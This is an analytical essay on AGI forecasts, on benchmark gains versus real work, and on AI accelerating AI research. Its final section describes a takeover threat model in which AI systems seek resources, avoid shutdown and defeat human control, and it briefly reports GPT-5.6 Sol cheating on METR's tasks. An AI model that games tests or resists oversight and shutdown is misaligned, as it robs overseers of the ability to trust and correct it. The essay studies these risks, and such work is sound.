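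LEAP also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring an AI system to perform at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a worker who outperforms 90% of their colleagues, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. LEAP's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 under this assumption gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

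Different definitions can't explain the whole gap of about twenty years between Hassabis and the panel, because rediscovering general relativity is at least as hard as most office work. The panel also answered in spring, before most of the year's mathematical results. Its experts were already underestimating time horizons, which is a reason to expect them to move their dates earlier. But Hassabis and Legg work for a company that sells AI, and others outside AI companies still expect a longer wait. The researcher Ege Erdil, for example, gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a November debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel.

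It may be hard to agree when any of these forecasts has come true. In September Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even with a named test, people can disagree, because scores can depend on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

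## Benchmark gains compared with performance at real work

Forecasters mostly define AGI by the work it could do, but most of the evidence about AI progress comes from tests. Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, need no knowledge of earlier conversations, and mostly have a result that a program can grade. In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how well agents do work assigned by the companies' own staff, and the agents did much worse than their benchmark results would suggest.

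### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers, including people who build research software or manage projects, gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would need. These times are rougher than those for METR's original tasks, because people had done most of METR's tasks.

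The agents' success rates generally rose, but in the last six months of the period, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the method and gave success rates without human intervention. The rate for tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

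OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. Researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. But the September report found notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring runs, which they do well. If monitoring grew from 10% of tasks to 40%, and the rest were coding tasks that agents get right 25% of the time, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Comparing tasks of the same length removes only part of this problem, since they can still differ in difficulty.

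An agent that fails more than half the time can still be very useful, because a researcher can run several at once and throw away the bad work. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. People still make the larger decisions. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

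### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses these figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete, and that the error is growing.

Naam used each model's ECI score to estimate its 80% horizon on METR's tasks, then compared that estimate with the 80% horizon implied by its developer's internal data. The benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which published data on its staff's tasks in the Gemini 4 Argon model card. He also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

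There are 1,602 minutes in 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Faisal also gives 9 minutes for Google but an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI, which would lower OpenAI's ratio from 133 to 100.

OpenAI's published success rates give a similar answer. METR's formula for success has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and how steeply success falls with task length, and two success rates are enough to calculate both. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour group is about 2.8 hours, and the midpoint of the next group is twice that. In October, the odds of success were 0.85 in the shorter group and 0.54 in the longer one. The natural logarithms of these odds differ by 0.46, so *b*, the steepness in METR's formula, is 0.46 per doubling of task length. The same calculation works for March.

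| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

In November, METR estimated the best models' 50% horizon at about 40 hours. If their 80% horizon is shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's was, it is about seven hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, so Naam's ratio of 33 is about right.

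His claim that the gap is growing depends much more on the choice of the 80% horizon. Faisal reports that, by Naam's count, the gap has roughly tripled since June. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows 3.9-fold in the seven months from March to October. OpenAI's implied 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold in that time, so the gap at 80% did triple. But the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, so the gap at 50% widened by only about half.

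The 50% horizon is more reliable because it is close to the task lengths that OpenAI reported. The 80% horizon is much shorter, so estimating it requires extending a line through two points. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. A small error in either success rate could create or remove most of the growth in the gap at 80%.

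### How much of the gap is real

Naam lists three objections to his argument: the ECI may be the wrong index, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index matters most for the larger ratios. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September is nearly four times the seven hours implied by METR's November results. So unless one model was far ahead of the others METR measured, much of the ratio of 133 comes from converting one index into another. Part of it could also come from Anthropic being ahead of other companies, because Naam compared the best model from any company with work done by OpenAI's and Google's models. Neither objection much weakens the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself and roughly agree with METR's measurements.

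Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. METR chose tasks that it believed people could finish, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that is in someone else's system, or to implement an idea that can't work. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time. Leaving those requests out would raise October's implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 44 and shorten the doubling time at 80% from 19 months to about six. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of requests are impossible, but even a modest share would undermine the claim that reliability is hardly improving.

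The two sets of human times may also refer to different people. METR bases its horizons on the times of skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code in a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know its code, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours. That difference would account for most of the gap on METR's scale. If some of the tasks are also impossible, the two effects together might account for all of it, although nobody has measured either effect on OpenAI's tasks.

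A ratio of 33 may also overstate the gap in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and all the internal 80% horizons are in that range. If the same is true of work at OpenAI and Google, a slightly better model could have a much longer horizon.

Naam is right that a manager who read that AI could do a week's work, and gave an agent a week of an experienced employee's work without supervision, would usually be disappointed. But the disappointment would come more from misusing METR's chart than from a fault in it. METR already says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The internal data are good evidence against reading the chart as a measure of work in general, but much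 weaker evidence that the trend is wrong.

### Tasks that a computer cannot mark

Reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests. It is harder to use when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research project. If benchmarks contain mostly verifiable tasks and companies train mostly on the same kind, benchmark scores will rise faster than ability at other tasks.

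In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November update, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports.

The models have improved at designing evaluations, though. A year earlier, METR had rated models' designs "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". But a few verbal grades on a small set of tasks aren't enough to estimate a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the researchers who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

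Even in programming, a solution can pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks that open-source developers had already completed in their own projects. The agent started from the same version of the code as the developers had, with the necessary software installed, and METR checked that the task descriptions gave enough information to do the work. The agent passed the developers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the passing solutions that METR reviewed was good enough to add to the project without changes. They typically lacked tests or documentation, or the code was of poor quality.

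This kind of marking, called holistic scoring, measures whether the whole result is usable. The gap between passing the tests and holistic scoring is a good reason to discount benchmark scores, but it can narrow, since tidying code and writing documentation don't seem to require a new kind of intelligence and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025. Still, METR found in a March 2026 note that the people who maintain the projects would reject many AI solutions that pass the tests on SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark.

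AI is not always better at work that can be verified. OpenAI's agents did worst at code for running models, even though engineers can test that code for speed and correct output. They did best at watching training runs, where telling a fault from ordinary noise can take some judgement. How much an agent needs to know about the company's systems may matter as much as whether a program can check the answer.

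### Trials with software developers

A randomised trial can show whether AI makes people faster, which success rates can't. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

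At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks in the trial took roughly that long. The trial shows that a model's horizon is a poor guide to its value to an expert. A tool that does as well as a newcomer can slow down someone who already knows the code, because they spend time explaining the task, waiting, and correcting the result. The trial is also a good reason to be cautious about the OpenAI survey, since people can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them.

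METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models did seem to make developers materially faster. But METR could no longer measure the effect properly, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up, not wanting to risk doing them without it. The study therefore missed the tasks on which AI probably helped most, so the true gain was likely larger than the data showed.

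Many developers had also started running agents on several tasks at once, but the trial design assumes that a person does one task at a time, with or without help. If a developer spends three hours supervising agents on four tasks, it is unclear how much of that time belongs to each.

The two studies are too different to give a rate of improvement. But AI went from slowing experts down to speeding them up within about a year, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to current models. The 2025 study also covered particular people doing particular work, so a beginner, or an expert in an unfamiliar project, might have gained from the same tools.

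### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to testing whether AI can replace a worker. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer about 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

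In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, while the same systems were doing very well on tests of science and programming. Many people took this as proof that benchmark scores were almost no guide to useful work. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

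This is strong evidence that AI is also progressing on tasks that a computer can't mark. People judge the projects, most of which are not programming, and the work may include drawings or animations with no single right answer. On the log-odds scale that Ho and colleagues' curve implies, the best score on these projects rose by 3.3 in 13 months, while FrontierMath scores rose by 3.5 in the year to the end of 2025. AI therefore improved at paid freelance work about as fast as it had on a very hard mathematics benchmark, starting later and from a similarly low score.

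Another rise of 3.3 would take the best score to about 95%. This is a guess from two data points, and the second depends on a single model that scored twice as high as its nearest rivals. Starting from the rivals' score of 21% and repeating their smaller rise gives about 73%. Companies may also begin to train their models on this kind of project, as they have for other benchmarks, which would make the index less informative about work in general.

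Even so, freelance projects are more clearly defined than most jobs. The client has already decided what to make, written it down and supplied the files. The index excludes projects that require talking to the client along the way, and nobody has to agree a budget or notice that the client asked for the wrong thing. A score of 95% would mean that AI could do most self-contained projects as well as a freelancer, but it would not show that AI could run the business that ordered them. Like METR's tasks, the index can't measure how far AI has surpassed people.

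### Level and rate

A low level of performance can be temporary if the rate of improvement is high. If AI's horizon on real work is a factor of *R* shorter than its horizon on tests, the time it needs to reach the current test level is:

delay = log2(*R*) × doubling time

Naam's ratio of 33 is about five doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, as on METR's tasks, AI would perform as well on real work as it now does on tests in about 18 months. It would take about 25 months with the five-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's 50% horizons, and about eight years with the 19-month doubling time implied by the 80% horizons.

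The disagreement about the rate therefore matters far more than the exact ratio. If the true ratio were 16 instead of 33, the delay would be only one doubling time shorter.

Most of the evidence on real work supports the faster rates. METR found similar exponential trends when it measured horizons in other fields, although the horizons differed greatly in length. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. OpenAI's unassisted success rate doubled in seven months, though changes in what researchers delegated also affected that figure. The slow rate comes from a single extrapolation to 80% reliability, which is very sensitive to small errors and impossible requests.

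The faster rates are more doubtful for work that depends on judgement. The evidence for such work is a few METR tasks on which models are still behind people, and nobody has a long enough record to calculate a trend. High reliability is a separate requirement. An agent that is right 80% of the time is useful if someone can check its work quickly, but if checking takes as long as doing the job, the employer saves no time. For that kind of work, a capability gap could open years later than the 50% horizons suggest.

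## AI as a contributor to AI research

Agents that fail at much of the work inside AI companies can still speed up the researchers who use them. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind AI progress. If AI now does part of that research, and better AI does a larger part, progress could be faster than in the past. METR's 3.6-month doubling time already includes some of this effect, because agents helped build the newest models. Adding AI's present help to a forecast based on that figure would count it twice, so the forecast would change only if the help keeps growing.

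### A model of the feedback

Economists have a standard way to describe research that gets harder as it advances. Applied to AI, it is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^*p* × *A*^(−*q*)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute to reach the same capability. *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much extra effort speeds up growth, and *q* measures how much harder it becomes to find new improvements once researchers have found the easy ones.

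If *q* is 1 and effort stays the same, the growth rate halves every time *A* doubles. AI companies have avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more computers, much as chip makers did to sustain Moore's law.

If AI does all the research, and a doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then *R* is proportional to *A* and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*p*−*q*). Growth then speeds up if *p* is larger than *q* and slows down if *p* is smaller. With *q* at 1 and *p* at 1.2, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 15% (a factor of 2^0.2). With *p* at 0.7, each doubling lowers it by about 19% (a factor of 2^(−0.3)).

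| *p*, with *q* = 1 | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 times the original | 35 months |
| 1.0 | Unchanged | 60 months |
| 0.7 | One eighth of the original | 15 years |

In the first case, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that efficiency would reach infinity in just under four years. Before then, *p* would have to fall or *q* would have to rise.

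The speedup depends only on the difference between the exponents, so it does not require a *p* above 1. If *p* is 0.7 and *q* is 0.5, growth speeds up by the same 15% per doubling. A *p* above 1 may seem too high, since doubling the effort would then more than double the growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the usual assumption that *p* is below 1 because researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's work.

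*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists including two at METR, defines self-sustaining acceleration as growth whose rate rises with the level of technology while outside inputs, such as human labour, stay fixed. In past studies of software and AI methods, researchers estimated that the rate does not rise under these conditions unless AI adds feedback of its own. They can't tell from the historical record whether AI will cause such acceleration, because AI did hardly any of the research that the record covers.

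The assumption that *R* rises in step with *A* also fails while people still do some of the work. If people must still do a fifth of the work in a research project at their old speed, the project can go at most five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. Better AI can raise this limit by taking over some of the work that people still do.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence about this feedback comes from METR, whose project at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's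 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

METR estimates a twofold speed-up since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR's team did not agree on it unanimously.

Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test tasks varies, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Progress at Anthropic was also rather slow before late 2025, which may make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

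Across all developers, METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do. Anthropic could also have sped up more than its rivals. The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to how fast AI is improving overall, since a gap between humans and AI depends on the best models from any company.

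METR says Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence because the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Outside readers have to rely on METR's judgment of how strong that evidence was. METR earns some trust by disclosing its possible conflicts of interest, including a job offer from Anthropic that one team member had declined. But the published numbers alone are consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to a nearly threefold one.

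### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The same share of the figure for all developers is only about 1.3.

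Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. Brinsa recounts that one researcher used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tries far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though METR heard of "signs of life".

Doubling the rate of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

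1. Capability depends on both training compute and methods. If only methods speed up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
2. Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.
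3. Faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner, so the required speed-up keeps growing. After several months it may be about tenfold.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as one that a company would value as much as having all its technical staff work four times as fast, including in meetings, without any AI. A tenfold speed-up in this sense is much better than having ten times as many staff, because it adds no people to coordinate. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for the AI Anthropic had at the time.

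In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and reported an average speed-up of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's tenfold figure. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the similarity between the two figures shouldn't count for much.

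Tadepalli (2026), in *R&amp;D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure on different grounds. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, since new ideas are worth little if nobody can test them. Tadepalli borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

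If labour and research compute both grew by the same extra factor, labour would account for 55% of the extra progress on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% includes the effect of both, AI's labour accounts for 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli also puts the share below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can run many more experiments without training its main models on more compute.

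In one sense, the extra research compute is also due to AI, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy it otherwise. The distinction between extra compute and better methods found by AI still matters for forecasts, because those methods can help AI improve further without more money or chips, while each further increase in research compute requires both.

### Measures of activity

AI companies publish several figures that have risen much faster than AI progress itself. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI data on the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Udinmwen reports that some were using up to $23,000 a day by November. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1%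 in February to over 26% in August.

In September OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but similarly cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

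These warnings fit METR's estimate. Spending on agents can rise sevenfold, or the amount of code eightfold, while progress only doubles, if much of the extra work has little value or has to wait for experiments. The activity figures are good evidence that researchers find the tools useful, but they are little help in judging whether *p* exceeds *q*.

Some of the speed-up may also be temporary. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly, but people still have to climb for the rest. If AI does research this way, each new model would bring a burst of easy improvements, and progress would slow again unless the next model could make harder ones.

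### Compute as a bottleneck

The main argument against runaway growth is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. Greenblatt's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose *p* is 1.2 when labour and research compute grow together. If compute stays fixed and only AI labour rises in step with *A*, the exponent on *A* falls to 0.55 × 1.2, or 0.66. With *q* at 1, the growth rate then falls by about 21% with every doubling of *A* instead of rising by 15%. Research can therefore speed up or slow down depending on whether companies keep adding chips.

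One reply is that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets researchers run twice as many useful experiments on the same chips, then effective research compute also rises with *A*, and the exponent returns to 1.2. This holds only for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of the biggest past gains came from ideas that show their value only at full scale.

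*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, estimates how well labour can replace compute, using data from four AI companies. One version of the analysis found that labour is a good substitute, while the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models, found that labour adds little without more compute. Data from four companies over a few years can't settle which version is right, and AI was doing very little of the research in that period.

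Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reads METR's assessment as partial evidence against the compute bottleneck. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now considers the first stage much stronger than he did before, and the third a little stronger. He argues, regarding the second, that faster labour alone couldn't have doubled the rate of progress if compute were already a severe bottleneck. He still considers it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later.

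This argument depends on the assumption that only labour sped up. If Tadepalli is right that research compute probably grew faster as well, Davidson's evidence on the second stage is weaker than it seems, because the doubling shows less about what labour could do alone.

### How forecasters changed their dates

The AI Futures Project made the largest revision. Its forecasts now focus on a "superhuman AI researcher", reached roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it an even chance before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

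METR's assessment was the biggest reason for the update. Kokotajlo's group estimates from it that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Early in the year, the group had judged events to be well behind that scenario. Less than three months before the update, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

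The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. The group also took its existing model, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast, and got a median of February 2027.

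That last result deserves the least trust. If an event happened that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, and the few simulated futures that included the event may not be a good guide to what comes next. The other methods agree better, but they all depend on roughly the same year of data, much of it from Anthropic. Other models have given much later dates. For example, a February 2026 model by Thomas Kwa in METR's *Notes*, with only eight parameters, put 99% automation of AI research in about 2032.

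Davidson agrees that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but treats whether progress will then keep accelerating as a separate question. He has changed his view on that question only moderately and thinks it could still go either way. He expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

A one-off gain of that size would offset much of the expected slowdown in spending. If training budgets stopped growing, maintaining the current pace would require methods to improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, about 2.1 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Research compute would have to keep up, though, and a company that can't afford larger training runs may not be able to afford many more experiments.

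Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical of the feedback itself. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he says it would require AI to keep improving its own efficiency over many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and roughly fixed data, perhaps making ten years' progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median of 2040 is for full automation, a much higher bar than automating AI research, so it is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 2027. He still expects progress to continue, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

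Patel, who hosted that debate, had until recently been closer to Erdil's view. Early in 2026 he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel changed his mind because of mathematics. Critics say AI can prove theorems but not open up new fields, and Patel replies that AI research depends less on opening up new fields than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method works. He also thinks many advances come from combining existing ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did.

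The comparison works for finding ideas but not for testing them. A computer can check a proof with little compute, while researchers often have to train a model, sometimes a large one, to find out whether a method works. AI could produce a thousand promising designs in a day, but a company might have enough chips to try only ten. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for improvements that show up in small, quick experiments, and gives less reason to expect that AI will overcome the compute bottleneck.

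### What would separate these views

Kokotajlo, Davidson and Erdil could all explain another year of fast progress, so it would not be enough to decide between them. The most useful observation would be the rate of progress at a company whose research compute was flat or growing at a steady, known rate. If progress kept speeding up there, the feedback would be strong enough to work without more chips. If progress sped up only where companies added research compute, Tadepalli's explanation would look more plausible, and the supply of chips would eventually limit progress.

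In the simple model, the growth rates for *p* = 1.2 and *p* = 0.7 would differ by a factor of two after two doublings of efficiency. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 spans a slightly smaller factor, so a measurement that precise could just about tell them apart. Two doublings would take about 16 months at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated for past progress, which was eight months per doubling. Those 16 months start only when AI does most of the research, because until then a growing share of AI labour can speed up progress even if *p* is below *q*.

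Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies track much of the data such a test requires, including how they divide their compute, how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and what share of research spending goes to computing rather than people. They consider most of this data fairly easy to collect. Some of it is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals.

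## When a capability gap is a reason for concern

Knowing exactly when a capability gap opens would not settle whether anyone should worry about it. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than any person, and nobody worries about that. A gap becomes a concern when machines overtake people in an ability those people depend on, or when people can no longer stop a machine that is doing harm.

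### What people could lose

People often accept work they couldn't have done themselves because they can check it. If an AI system wrote a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that ran to millions of lines, nobody could read it all, but a computer could check every step. Very little other work can be checked this way. If an AI system redesigns a pension scheme, the faults may not show for years, and people who can't follow its reasoning have to trust its past record or ask another AI.

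The more work AI does, the harder it is to check, even when people understand it. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a day to a company's software and its engineers have time to read 50. If the engineers choose at random, they have a 5% chance of reading any particular harmful change. In a September 2026 note, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes a warning from OpenAI that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand" if AI improves itself without them.

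An AI system's speed can be a problem even if the system is no cleverer than a person. If someone needs five minutes to notice a fault and stop a system that takes ten actions a second, it will take 3,000 actions in that time. The technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of hiring, where AI can now unfairly reject good applicants in bulk, while people used to do so one at a time.

People could also lose bargaining power. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, which gives ordinary people some influence over both. Suppose an AI system can do a job that pays $50,000 a year, but the computing costs $200,000. If that cost falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the AI will cost the same as the worker in one year and a quarter as much in two. Threatening to leave would then give the worker little bargaining power, even if the AI did exactly what its owner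 wanted.

When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that used their brains. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks where they would move if machines replaced that work too, and the answer is hard to see. So far, jobs have survived better than this suggests. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, points out that AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly the same. One reason he gives is that there is almost no limit to how much people could translate. But extra demand protects jobs only while some of the extra work still needs a person.

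### The argument from a gap to catastrophe

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky and Soares, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argue that AI systems could take control from people altogether and perhaps kill everyone. Their versions differ, but the shared argument goes roughly like this:

| Step | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers build AI far more capable than people in most fields | Capability |
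| 2. These systems pursue goals over long periods | Goals |
| 3. Training does not reliably give them the goals that developers intend | Goals |
| 4. For most goals, it helps to gain resources and avoid being switched off | Goals |
| 5. The systems can defeat attempts to stop them | Capability and control |
| 6. People get no second chance | Control |

Step 3 is plausible because training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model whose goal is to write good code and one whose goal is only to pass the tests may look identical until there is a way to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks shows that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but cheating on a test is very different from having a long-term plan. Bostrom adds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so people can't count on a very intelligent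 system to be kind.

Step 4 follows fairly easily for a system with an open-ended goal. If the goal is to prove as many theorems as possible, more computers will help, and the system will prove none if someone switches it off. The step is much weaker for a system whose only goal is to finish a small job by Friday, so the strength of the argument depends a lot on what kind of systems developers build.

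For step 5, MIRI compares humans with chimpanzees. The two have broadly similar brains, but humans crossed some threshold that made the results of their thinking radically different. One objection is that for most of their history, humans weren't much more powerful than chimpanzees. They became more powerful by accumulating knowledge and tools over many generations. AI systems start with much of that knowledge because they learn from human writing, but they don't start with factories, armies or legal rights.

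Yudkowsky and Soares base step 6 on a difficulty with testing. Engineers usually learn from failures, but AI developers can safely practise only on systems too weak to take over. They would have to trust that the same methods still work on the first system that could.

If each of the six steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be 26%. At 50% each, it would be less than 2%. So people who disagree moderately about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion. Past progress in AI supports step 1 and part of step 5, but none of the claims about goals.

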